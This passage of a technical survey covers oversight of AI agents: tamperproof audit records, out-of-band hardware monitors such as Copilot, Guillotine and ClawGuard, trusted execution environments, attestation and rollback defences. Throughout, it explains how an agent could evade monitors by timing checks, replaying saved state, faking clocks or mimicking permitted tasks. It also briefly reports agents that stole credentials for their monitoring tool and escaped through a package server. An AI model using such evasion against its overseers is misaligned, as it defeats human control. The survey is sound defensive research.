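Their recorder also makes logs easier to search. In a simulated attack, the investigators wanted to know which security rule had evaluated a harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the recorder's labelled fields returned only the relevant one. Detailed records create a privacy problem, however, because a log of everything the agent reads may contain the payroll. The recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so the company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without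 revealing the others.

### Keeping the agent's hands off the evidence

A record of tool calls can miss the cause of a failure. Suppose the user tells the agent never to contact customers, and the harness drops that instruction when it shortens a long conversation. If the agent later emails a customer, the tool log shows the email but not the lost instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore has the harness write a record whenever information moves between the agent's working context, its history, its long-term memory and the outside world. The model writes none of these records, because it may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness keeps them, along with the list of active approvals, in a store that the agent can't modify.

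Shah and Kathrotia tested a prototype on 120 ordinary runs and 120 with planted faults. A log of tool calls alone identified the step that caused the failure in 16.7% of the faulty runs, and the full records did so in 98.3%. The faults were of kinds the records were designed to capture, so the full records may do worse on failures that nobody anticipated. Most records took between 12 and 23 microseconds to write. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the agent can't compromise the harness, and they leave two problems open: actions through channels that the harness doesn't log, and an agent that floods the log with events.

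*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) makes recording part of the permission check. Its subagents can only propose changes, and a supervising "meta-agent" accepts or declines each one. Only the meta-agent can write to the append-only log, and every decision produces exactly one entry. As long as changes can only be made through the meta-agent's decisions, no subagent can change anything without leaving a record.

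Whoever runs the harness may also have reasons to rewrite the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log that the operator runs alongside the agent still requires outsiders to trust the operator. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) has the services that the agent calls do the recording. Each service signs a receipt for the request it received, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public hash-tree log. The agent and its operator never hold the signing keys, so they can't forge a receipt from an honest service.

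Such receipts would give the company reliable evidence that its agent had downloaded a package. They would not reveal that the agent had read the payroll file on its own machine, because no outside service took part. If the agent then sent the payroll to an accomplice's server, the accomplice could withhold the receipt. Figuera acknowledges these limits and the commercial problem that services have to choose to issue receipts, and none currently has a reason to.

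## Monitors on separate hardware

A log host protects only the entries it receives, and an agent that controls its own machine's kernel can send the log host false ones. Engineers have tried to solve this by monitoring the machine from separate hardware, though few real systems have been fully separate. A fully separate monitor has its own processor, so it keeps running when the agent controls the host's kernel, and its own memory, which the agent's programs can't write to. It also has its own power supply, so it stays on when the host is shut down, and its own channel to its operators, so its alerts don't pass through the host.

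### Copilot

A rootkit is a set of programs that an intruder installs after taking control of a machine, mainly to hide his presence. The most sophisticated ones alter the kernel. In the early 2000s, programs for detecting rootkits ran on the infected machine and relied on its kernel for information, which could be false if a rootkit had altered the kernel.

In 2004, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues described Copilot, a monitor that ran on a small computer on an expansion card. The card plugged into the PCI bus, which connects devices such as network cards to the rest of a machine and lets them read main memory without going through the processor. Copilot used this access to inspect the kernel. Every 30 seconds, it hashed the instructions of the kernel and its loaded modules, along with the system call table, which lists the address of the kernel's routine for each kind of request. Most rootkits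 of the time redirected entries in that table. Copilot reported any change in the hashes to a laptop over a separate cable, and the laptop could regularly check that the card was still reporting.

Copilot detected all 12 rootkits that Petroni and colleagues installed, each within 30 seconds. It could also detect a new rootkit if the rootkit altered something Copilot hashed, because it checked for any change rather than for traces of known rootkits. Checking every 30 seconds reduced a web server's throughput by 0.84%. The reduction rose to 3.8% with checks every five seconds and 13.5% with continuous checking, probably because the card competed with the rest of the machine for memory and the bus.

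The card was not fully separate from the host, because it drew its power from the host's bus. An intruder who controlled the host could disable the card by resetting the bus, though this would also interrupt other devices, and the laptop would register the missing reports. More importantly, Copilot couldn't pause the host's processor or read its registers, so it could detect changes but not prevent them. It was not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, since no access had to pass through it.

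An intruder might also undo his changes before the next check. If he alters the kernel for three seconds at a time and can't predict when Copilot will check it, each alteration has about a 3/30 = 10% chance of coinciding with a check. Over 20 alterations, Copilot has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of detecting at least one. If he knows the schedule, he can avoid every check. Petroni and colleagues suggested randomising the intervals, which would make the timing a secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

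Copilot also took its reference hashes from a running kernel that the administrator assumed was clean, so it would have accepted a rootkit that was already installed. A person had to judge whether each reported change was an attack or routine maintenance, such as loading a driver.

Later designs addressed some of these limits. *KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues) replaced periodic checks with external hardware that responds to events, and used it to monitor kernel data that changes in normal use. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) describes a monitor that runs on a coprocessor Intel already supplies. This avoids the extra card, but the company then has to trust the coprocessor's firmware.

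### Server management controllers

Almost every server already contains a second computer called the baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard with its own firmware and network interface. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, see the server's console and update the server's firmware, even when the operating system has crashed or the server is off. If the bug-fixing agent took over its server's kernel, an engineer could still cut the power through the controller.

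The same powers make the controller a valuable target, because an intruder who takes it over controls the server from beneath the kernel and any hypervisor. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass the login in MegaRAC, AMI's controller software, which several server makers use. *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), places the flaw in the Redfish Host Interface, which connects software on the server to the controller. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and could let attackers install malware, modify firmware or damage the motherboard. On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic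 First*.

Repairs have not always worked. In January 2025, the server maker Supermicro fixed a flaw that let attackers install malicious firmware on its controllers despite an authenticity check. Ivanov (2026), of the security company Binarly, reports that his colleagues bypassed that fix and then the ones that followed. Supermicro issued more patches in January 2026. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure* says that every affected motherboard needs a controller update and that some need transitional firmware first.

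Servers built for AI have the same weakness. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability record, covers several of NVIDIA's HGX and DGX systems, which have another management controller besides the baseboard controller. Someone with administrator access to the baseboard controller could gain administrator access to the other controller, and then run code or tamper with data.

In August 2026 the security researcher HD Moore, co-founder of runZero, announced 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in controllers from eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that an internet-wide scan found about 51,000 devices responding to the usual management protocol. Nearly half would give anyone a password hash, from which an attacker could try to recover the password. Some affected machines held a million dollars' worth of graphics processors and had a web login with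 no password. A month earlier, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) had reported that more than 36,000 controllers on the internet were still open to a flaw known since 2013.

An AI agent is usually already inside the company's network, so the controllers there matter more. Moore surveyed more than 120,000 of them and found at least one critical vulnerability in 29%, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Many of the new flaws can only be exploited after logging in, so an agent without credentials for the controller could not use them. However, the OpenAI agents of July 2026 had stolen credentials for the sensors of the tool monitoring them.

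A controller may not have a separate channel. Kerner explains that on many servers, the host and the controller share a single network port. After a reset, the controller can get an address on whatever network that port is connected to. A company could then believe its controllers were out-of-band when they were on the same network as its agents. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises companies to put controllers on a dedicated management network and accept connections only from trusted addresses. An AI company could check the setup by trying to reach its controllers from inside an agent's sandbox.

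### Guillotine's separate cores

Copilot could read the host's memory but not stop its processor. A management controller can stop the server, but it exposes a large amount of firmware to attack. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose hardware that could both inspect and stop an AI model while giving the model almost nothing to attack. They presented the design at an operating systems workshop, without a prototype or measurements.

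In Mickens and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is the AI model itself, after training, when it is answering requests and using tools. It may be malicious and may study its sandbox for a way out. They also want to prevent runaway self-improvement.

A modern processor has several cores, each of which can run a program. On an ordinary machine, a hypervisor and its guests share cores, so information can leak between them through the caches. Guillotine therefore has model cores, which run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores, which run only the hypervisor. Each kind has its own memory and caches, and no wire connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory.

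A hypervisor core can inspect a model core, but not the reverse. It can pause the model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. It can set a watchpoint, which signals when the model touches a chosen memory location. It can also wipe the model core's caches, in case the model has hidden information there. Pausing the model core removes one of Copilot's main difficulties, that memory could change while the monitor was reading it.

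The hypervisor core also fixes which areas of memory hold executable instructions, so the model can't write new machine code and run it. But many programming languages run through an interpreter, a program that reads a script as data and carries it out. If the company installs one for its bug-fixing agent, the agent can write and run new scripts without creating any executable memory.

A key goal for Mickens and colleagues is to keep the model from learning how the sandbox works. This fits poorly with Kerckhoffs's principle, especially as they also want regulations to include formal specifications for such hypervisors, which a model might well read. But the main protection doesn't depend on secrecy, because even a model that knew the circuit design would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.

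### One request through Guillotine

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs on Guillotine and needs a software package. Before the model starts, the operators' control console uses remote attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and runs the approved hypervisor. The console then triggers loading of the model. A port is a capability to use one particular device. The hypervisor gives the model a port for the network card but not for the disk that holds the payroll.

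1. The model core writes its request, "fetch this package from the package server", into a region of memory that both kinds of core can reach.
2. It then writes to the port's address, which interrupts a hypervisor core. The hardware limits the rate of interrupts, so the model can't paralyse the hypervisor with a flood of them.
3. The hypervisor core records the request and examines it. A misbehaviour detector can review the request together with the model's memory.
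4. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core contacts the package server itself over an encrypted connection. Its certificate warns the server that a potentially dangerous model is behind the request.
5. The hypervisor core records the reply, puts it in the shared region and interrupts the model core, which reads it.

The hypervisor core would need to copy the request into its own memory before examining it. Otherwise the model could change the request between the check and the connection.

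The model core can't contact any device directly, so every request must take this route. If built as described, the hardware would come closer to complete mediation than any of the software monitors for agents, which rely on a kernel or a virtual machine to close the other routes. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through a package server that OpenAI had allowed them to use. On Guillotine, the hypervisor core would have passed on the same traffic unless it or the detector recognised an attack on the server.

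Guillotine hypervisors also refuse connections from one another, to prevent models from working together to improve themselves. Models could still leave messages on a third machine, as the OpenAI agents did.

### Isolation levels, votes and heartbeats

Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the model | What restarting it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its ports under the normal checks | – |
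| Probation | The console restricts its inputs or outputs, or adds logging | A vote |
| Severed | It loses all ports, but its cores stay on for examination | A vote |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | A vote and reconnected cables |
| Decapitation | The same, but the switches damage the cables | A vote and new cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | New equipment |

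At the "severed" level, investigators can feed the model simulated replies and watch how it responds. The software hypervisor can move the model to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one.

Seven administrators share authority over the console, which relaxes the isolation only if five agree but tightens it if three agree. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers because a model might persuade or deceive some of the administrators. The model would have to win over five to loosen its restrictions. It would also need five to prevent a tightening, because the other two would fall short of three votes.

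Suppose the model has a 10% chance of winning over each administrator, independently of the others. The probability that it wins over at least five is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about 1 in 5,700. Independence is the weak point in this calculation. Seven colleagues who read the same persuasive report, or who all want to meet the same deadline, may well make the same mistake.

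The bias towards safety would also let three hostile administrators shut the model down and keep it down, since the other four couldn't reach five votes. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 2.6%. The rule as written makes no exception for the last two levels, so three people could also order the destruction of the equipment. A real deployment would probably need a higher threshold for irreversible steps.

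The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange heartbeats, short messages that each sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. If either side stops receiving them, Guillotine goes offline. With Copilot, a missing report only prompted an administrator to investigate. Guillotine's automatic response doesn't depend on anyone's judgement under pressure, but a loose cable could take the model out of service. A hypervisor core can also keep sending heartbeats while its detector misses every attack.

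### What Guillotine would cost, and whom it trusts

Nobody sells a processor of this design. Mickens and colleagues argue that parts of it would be simpler than in today's chips, because a model core needs none of the special modes and memory tables that let a guest share a core with a hypervisor. But a chip maker would have to design and test the new layout, and AI companies would have to replace their existing machines.

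The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a language model's calculations may be a bigger obstacle. Guillotine treats a GPU as a device, so the model core can reach it only through a port. Suppose producing one word takes 500 separate GPU requests and the hypervisor core spends two microseconds on each. That adds a millisecond per word, a 10% slowdown for a model that produces 100 words a second. Examining each request thoroughly would take far longer. Guillotine would also need to restrict the GPUs' direct access to memory.

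Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They therefore propose that governments require it for models that pose systemic risks, and reduce the legal liability of companies that comply. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the tamper-resistant casings and kill switches, and to look for extra hardware that a model had persuaded a technician to install.

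The design depends most heavily on the misbehaviour detector, which is its least developed part. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box that receives observations from the hypervisor and returns a verdict. They suggest several kinds, including some that would screen the model's inputs and outputs and others that would watch the model's internal calculations and interrupt or alter them when they entered a dangerous region. They don't choose one or estimate how often it would err, yet they place the detector in the trusted computing base (TCB).

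They also describe the detector as part of the software hypervisor, which they want engineers to keep simple and verify formally, as the seL4 team did with its kernel. A detector that can judge a powerful model's conduct would probably be a large learned model, which nobody could verify in that way. It would also have to process data from the suspect model, so a flaw in the detector might give that model influence inside the hypervisor. Running the detector on a third set of cores, with authority only to request a stricter level, would limit the damage.

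If the detector fails, Guillotine's hardware still protects the log and kill switches, and it still limits the model to its ports. Only fixed rules would then block a harmful request sent through those ports.

### ClawGuard

Every monitor described so far has some connection to the machine it watches. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with no such connection, which picks up the faint radio waves that a computer gives off as it works.

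These waves come from changing electric currents. A chip's power use is roughly

P ≈ αCV²f,

where α measures how much of the circuitry is switching, C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Compressing a file, querying a database and waiting for a network reply involve different amounts of switching in the processor and memory, so each produces its own pattern over several seconds. An intruder with full control of the operating system can forge its logs, but he can't edit a recording that a separate radio has made.

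Gan and colleagues put two radio receivers two centimetres from a laptop running an AI agent, one to follow activity in the processor and the other to follow the memory. Their system, ClawGuard, is meant to detect hijacking, in which an attacker adds, removes or replaces steps in the agent's work. The hardware costs about $1,500. In the original version, the software divides a 20-second recording into 79 half-second windows that start a quarter of a second apart. It uses short windows because a brief attack could disappear in the average of a long recording. The software computes 320 statistics for each window and corrects them for temperature and drift. A classifier made of 500 decision trees labels each window as background, normal work or an attack, and the system combines the labels into a verdict on the recording.

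On 11,800 recordings, ClawGuard flagged all 1,650 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.16% of the 10,150 normal recordings, or about 118. Attacks were far more common in this test than they would be in ordinary use. If one recording in 1,000 contained an attack, the same error rates would produce nearly 12 false alarms for each attack detected. Monitoring an agent around the clock would produce 4,320 twenty-second recordings and about 50 false alarms a day.

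The result also depended partly on an artefact. Gan and colleagues had tuned one receiver to 1.8 gigahertz, expecting to pick up the processor's activity. They later found that the signal there partly reflected the laptop's power management, which changes the processor's speed. They surveyed the spectrum, chose two better frequencies and recorded the attacks again. On the new recordings, ClawGuard classified 88.3% correctly and detected 90.3% of attacks, but it flagged 30% of background recordings as attacks. After filtering, the new recordings covered 14 of the 22 kinds of attack. They also included idle periods but no ordinary agent tasks, so they provide little evidence of how well ClawGuard can tell an attack from legitimate work at these frequencies.

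Identifying the agent's exact activity was much harder. With three kinds of task, the classifier scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but with 16 kinds it scored only 0.146. The statistics carried about 18 times as much information about the recording session as about the task, largely because temperature and other conditions drifted. Gan and colleagues tested on sessions left out of the training data, which guards against counting recognition of a session as recognition of a task. They report that the system still transfers poorly to other devices and days without recalibration. Tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, had too few recordings for a reliable score.

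ClawGuard is meant to compare the observed task sequence with a trusted plan that the operators keep elsewhere, but Gan and colleagues haven't yet tested this comparison at scale. Their experiments also used event records from the agent's own machine to locate each task in the recording. A hijacked machine could falsify those records, so a deployed version would have to rely on the plan's schedule, which an intruder might not follow.

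An intruder who knows about the radios could shape an attack to resemble a permitted task, or split it into bursts shorter than half a second. Gan and colleagues leave near-perfect imitation as an open problem and assume that nobody jams or tampers with the receivers. ClawGuard's independence from the host's software protects only the recording, because the intruder still controls the activity that the radios record.

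### The semantic gap

A rule such as "the agent must not read the payroll" refers to agents, files and reading. A monitor on separate hardware receives memory contents or radio signals, in which none of these is labeled. Engineers call the difference between raw observations and their meaning the semantic gap.

Copilot had to cross a small gap even to find the kernel's instructions. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations, and the card could request only physical ones. For the main part of the Linux kernel, the translation was a subtraction. For example, the virtual address C0100000, in hexadecimal, corresponded to

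C0100000 − C0000000 = 00100000.

Modules that the kernel loaded later had no such fixed relation. To find them, Copilot had to read the kernel's own translation tables from memory, so it relied on data that an intruder in the kernel could change.

Hashing avoided most of the remaining gap, because Copilot could detect changes to the kernel's instructions without interpreting them. This works only for memory that should stay the same. The kernel's list of running programs changes constantly, so a monitor has to interpret the list to detect whether someone has hidden a program. Copilot might also read the list halfway through an update. A Guillotine hypervisor core could pause the machine and get a consistent copy, but it would still have to interpret that copy.

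Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2018) modified firmware on the main processor to report its behaviour to an isolated coprocessor as it runs. The coprocessor therefore doesn't have to reconstruct events from raw memory. But it is less independent, because the reports come from the code it is supposed to check, and an intruder who gains enough control over that code could stop or falsify them.

| Monitor | What it observes | What someone must infer |
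|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Kernel memory, every 30 seconds | Whether a change is an attack or routine maintenance |
| Chevalier and colleagues' coprocessor | Reports from modified firmware | Whether the reported behaviour is normal and the reports are genuine |
| Guillotine | Every port request, and the memory and registers of a paused core | Whether a request or an internal state is a sign of harm |
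| ClawGuard | Radio emissions at two frequencies | Which task ran and whether the plan allowed it |

Better analysis can narrow the gap only when the observations contain the necessary information. Let o(x) be what a monitor observes when the machine performs action x. If x is permitted, y is forbidden and

o(x) = o(y),

then any rule that uses only these observations must either accept both actions or reject both. Suppose the bug-fixing agent may send a source file to the release server but instead sends a payroll file of the same size. The processor, memory and network card do nearly the same work, so ClawGuard would probably receive nearly the same signal.

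Guillotine's hypervisor cores can observe far more, including the contents of the file. They could also read the model's internal state, but researchers only partly understand the billions of numbers that make it up. Mickens and colleagues describe current methods for interpreting models as fragile, and note that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer. Port requests are much easier to interpret because each one has to name a device and, for a network connection, a destination, both of which a fixed rule can use. However, if the agent encrypts the payroll before sending it, the hypervisor can learn only the data's destination and size, unless it also finds the key or the original file in the model's memory.

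## Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Nobody sells Guillotine's processor, but many server chips already on sale offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from the machine it runs on. On a shared server, a hypervisor normally protects itself from its guests and can read everything they do, whereas a TEE protects a guest from the hypervisor, the operating system and the people who run the machine. Organisations that process sensitive data on rented servers have been the main users of TEEs. A company overseeing an AI could use one to run a monitor on a machine that the AI has taken over.

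### How a TEE keeps its host out

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga et al., 2023) explains that the processor keeps a separate encryption key for each protected machine and never reveals it to software. Data is readable inside the processor, which encrypts it before writing it to main memory. A hypervisor that reads this memory gets only encrypted data, and if it changes anything, the processor detects the change when it next loads the data. When the hypervisor interrupts the protected machine, the TDX Module, a small program signed by Intel, hides the contents of the processor's registers.

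The TDX Module also measures the software. As the hypervisor builds the protected machine, the module hashes the initial contents of its memory into a register. Four more registers cover software that loads later, such as the guest's kernel. No program can set these four directly. It can only extend them:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

where m is the hash of the new component. The final value depends on every component and on their order, as in a hash chain. If someone loads an altered kernel, nobody can feasibly find a later component that restores the expected value.

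Finally, the manufacturer builds secret key material into the chip. Keys that depend on this material let a remote party check that the measurements came from the processor.

This arrangement removes the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff from the trusted computing base (TCB). The processor, Intel's signed programs and everything inside the protected machine remain in it. Intel publishes the TDX Module's source code, but customers have to trust that the signed version matches it.

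### Processes, virtual machines and GPUs

TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, compare the main designs for use with AI agents:

| Design | What it protects | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one process, called an enclave | Very little software to trust | Too little protected memory for most whole agents |
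| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Runs existing software with few changes | The guest's operating system joins the TCB |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The same, with four privilege levels inside the guest | The same |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | A GPU's memory and calculations | Covers a model's weights while it runs | Needs a processor with its own TEE |

AMD's design first encrypted the guest's memory, then added protection for its registers, and now also stops the hypervisor from corrupting or rearranging the guest's memory.

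The choice between an enclave and a protected virtual machine affects whether a monitor meets Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. A thousand-line rule checker could fit in an SGX enclave, but in a protected virtual machine it would normally share the trusted computing base with millions of lines of Linux code.

A learned judge needs a GPU, and NVIDIA's Hopper chips were the first GPUs with a TEE, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The GPU blocks outside access to its protected memory, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured the slowdown on NVIDIA's newer B300. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but language model serving lost 13% to 27% of its throughput. Each transfer to the GPU took about 330 microseconds to set up, and transfers that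 normally overlap had to run one at a time. Changing one scheduling option recovered 57% of the lost throughput in one test. These results come mostly from single runs, but they suggest that a company could afford to run a large judge in a GPU's TEE.

### Remote attestation step by step

Encrypted memory is of little use to a distant party who can't tell whether the right program is inside it. Remote attestation supplies the evidence. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's monitor runs in a TDX machine and signs the code it approves. A key server elsewhere holds the signing key and should release it only to the genuine monitor. Following the procedure that Cheng and colleagues describe, the exchange could go like this:

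1. **Challenge.** The key server sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
2. **Measurement.** The monitor creates a temporary pair of keys and asks the TDX Module for a report. The report contains the measurement registers, the version of the processor's security software, and a hash of the nonce and the monitor's temporary public key.
3. **Signature.** An Intel program in an SGX enclave on the same machine confirms that the report came from this processor and signs it. Engineers call the signed report a quote.
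4. **Certificate chain.** The key server checks the signature, then the certificates that link the signing key to the individual machine and the machine to Intel. It also checks that Intel hasn't revoked any of them.
5. **Comparison.** The key server compares the measurements with reference values, which the company computed from the version of the monitor that its engineers reviewed.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the signing key with the monitor's temporary public key and sends it.

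The agent may carry all these messages, but it can't read the signing key because only the monitor has the temporary pair's private key. It also can't reuse an earlier quote, because that quote contains a different nonce.

A GPU adds its own attestation report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of evidence has passed verification.

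*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet engineering community's general architecture for attestation. It separates the machine that produces the evidence from the verifier that evaluates it and the party that relies on the verifier's result. The relying party distrusts the machine by default, so a key server in that role withholds the key unless it receives a valid result.

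### What a valid quote leaves open

An attestation quote shows that a genuine processor loaded software with particular measurements. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that Intel's certificates establish only that the quote came from a genuine platform, and customers have to judge its contents. If the reviewed monitor has a flaw, its measurements will still match the expected values.

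A quote also does not cover what the software does later. A malformed request could exploit the monitor a second after it starts, without changing the measurements taken when it loaded. Cheng and colleagues point out that TDX leaves the guest's owner responsible for stopping an attacker from diverting a program into instructions it should not run. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. Frequent challenges shorten the time between checks, but they help only if the new measurements cover whatever changed.

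An AI model's behaviour is even harder to infer from a measurement. A hash of its weights identifies the model, but the same weights produce different outputs in different conversations, and sometimes for the same input. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

A standard quote does not show where the processor is, which matters because someone with physical access may be able to extract the keys that sign quotes. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) proposes requiring a second quote from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that the cloud provider has certified. Both quotes cover some of the same start-up measurements, and cryptographic links tie them to one machine, so an operator can't combine a processor in a basement with a TPM in a data centre.

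This makes the cloud provider responsible for guarding the building. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with customers' machines. Their argument is weaker for an AI company that runs its own data centre, because the company certifying the location would also be the one whose claims an outsider wants to check.

### Putting the monitor inside

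An agent that takes over the hypervisor on its server can also control an ordinary monitor running there. If the monitor runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the agent can't read the monitor's signing key or rewrite its rules unless the TEE leaks. The monitor is therefore close to tamperproof, although it shares a machine with the agent and isn't fully out-of-band.

The TEE does not provide complete mediation. An agent that controls the host can open the host's files and use its network card without going through the monitor. The monitor protects only resources that cannot be used without its approval. For example, the release server can reject code that lacks the monitor's signature. The company can also encrypt the payroll with a key that exists only inside the TEE, since the agent could read an unencrypted copy on the host's disk.

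The host also supplies the monitor's inputs, so the signature has to cover the hash of the exact file. Otherwise the agent could show the monitor one file and release another.

### Withheld messages, false clocks and old state

A hostile host can stop the monitor because it controls the protected machine's memory allocation, processor time and devices. Cheng and colleagues state that TDX can't guarantee availability. The host can also discard the monitor's alerts, although encryption prevents it from altering them.

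The host can also give the monitor the wrong time, since many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. For example, if the monitor limits the agent to twenty emails an hour but relies on the host's clock, the agent can send twenty emails, move the clock forward and send twenty more.

Replaying old state has the same effect. The monitor encrypts its email count and saves it to the host's disk, so the agent can't edit it. But the agent can copy the file when the count is zero, send twenty emails, put the copy back and restart the monitor. The old file is authentic, and attestation still succeeds because the monitor's code is unchanged. The agent could restore a withdrawn permission in the same way. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) gives the example of a controller that reloads an older, vulnerable version of a program. Forough and colleagues add that audit logs and agents' memories are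 open to such attacks.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which can only go up, in hardware or on a machine that the host can't reset. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) applies it to PALÆMON, a service that manages secrets for protected programs. Let v be the version number stored with the data and c the value of the counter. On starting, PALÆMON checks that

v = c

and exits if the numbers differ. It then raises c before accepting any request, so the saved version stays behind until the service brings the two back into agreement and can restart. An old copy fails the test because its v is too low. A second copy that the host starts alongside the first fails too, which prevents an agent from running two monitors and getting twenty emails from each.

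SGX's counters allow at most 20 increments a second and wear out with use, so PALÆMON does not increment one for every update. A monitor that incremented one for each action couldn't keep up with an agent making 50 requests a second.

A crash also leaves v behind c, so it can prevent a restart even when there is no attack. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that a protected program can't distinguish a server crash from an attack that restores old state. *Rollbaccine* (2025) therefore separates detection, which on its own turns the attack into a denial of service, from recovering enough data to continue.

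A denial of service against the monitor is tolerable if it also stops the agent. In a fail-closed design, any action that needs the monitor's approval stays blocked until the approval arrives. A separate gateway or release server has to enforce this, since the agent could remove a block on its own host. An agent gains by silencing a monitor that only raises alerts, but if the release server requires a fresh signature from the monitor for each release, an agent that silences the monitor cannot release anything.

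Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog for machines that need to recover by themselves. It is a timer in protected hardware that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh evidence that the system is healthy. Mickens and colleagues chose a stricter response for Guillotine, whose hypervisor reboots into offline isolation if it fails one of its internal checks.

If the system fails closed, an agent could halt all of the company's releases by repeatedly stopping the monitor, and engineers with a deadline would be tempted to switch off the signature check. The approach suits software releases better than equipment that has to keep running, such as hospital ventilators.

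### Putting the AI inside

A company may also want to run the AI itself in a TEE, where encryption protects the model's weights from thieves and its users' conversations from the cloud provider's staff. On a recent NVIDIA system, the protection covers prompts, generated text, weights and intermediate calculations, in memory and in transit between chips.

If the AI is the guest and the overseer is the host, a TEE protects the AI from the overseer. A hypervisor outside the TEE can't search the AI's memory for stolen passwords or examine its internal calculations, which an overseer may need to do. Guillotine lets the overseer inspect the model but prevents the model from inspecting the overseer.

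The host still controls the AI's resources. It can cut the AI's processor time, refuse it a network connection or switch off the machine, because a TEE does not guarantee availability to the software inside it, whether that is a monitor or an AI. But the host has to decide when to do so from what it can observe from outside, such as the size and destination of messages. The TEE itself does not limit what the AI may send.

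*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes an extreme case in which an agent generates its own keys inside a TEE and nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract them or inspect its state. The agent keeps its earnings in its own digital wallet and spends them on computing. Its former owner couldn't revoke the keys, having never held them, and switching off one server might not stop the agent if it had already paid for another.

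A company can avoid much of this by putting a monitor in the TEE with the AI and giving the monitor higher privileges. AMD's SEV-SNP has four privilege levels inside a guest, so in principle a monitor at the top level could inspect an agent at the bottom level while both stayed hidden from the cloud provider. TDX gives less help in separating programs inside one guest, according to Forough and colleagues. The company would also have to prevent the agent from using the GPU without the monitor's involvement.

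### Proving to an outsider what ran

Users and regulators often have only a company's word that it runs a particular safeguard. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to provide evidence. A developer puts a public program f, which contains an open-source guardrail, into a TEE. The hardware measures f, and f then loads the developer's private agent and controls its inputs and outputs. For a user's request x and the reply r, the TEE signs a document containing the measurement of f and

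d = Hash(x, r).

The user compares the measurement with the published code and recomputes d from the request and the reply. The developer does not have to reveal the agent's instructions.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Their checks caught every simulated attempt to change the guardrail's code, the signed document or the reply. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and replies 25% to 38% slower, and signing took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent.

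The proof shows only that the guardrail ran, not that it worked. In the experiments, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. If f lets the agent run arbitrary commands inside the TEE, the agent may bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. The experiments also called GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the evidence could at most show which service f had contacted. Proving which model ran would require attesting the weights as well.

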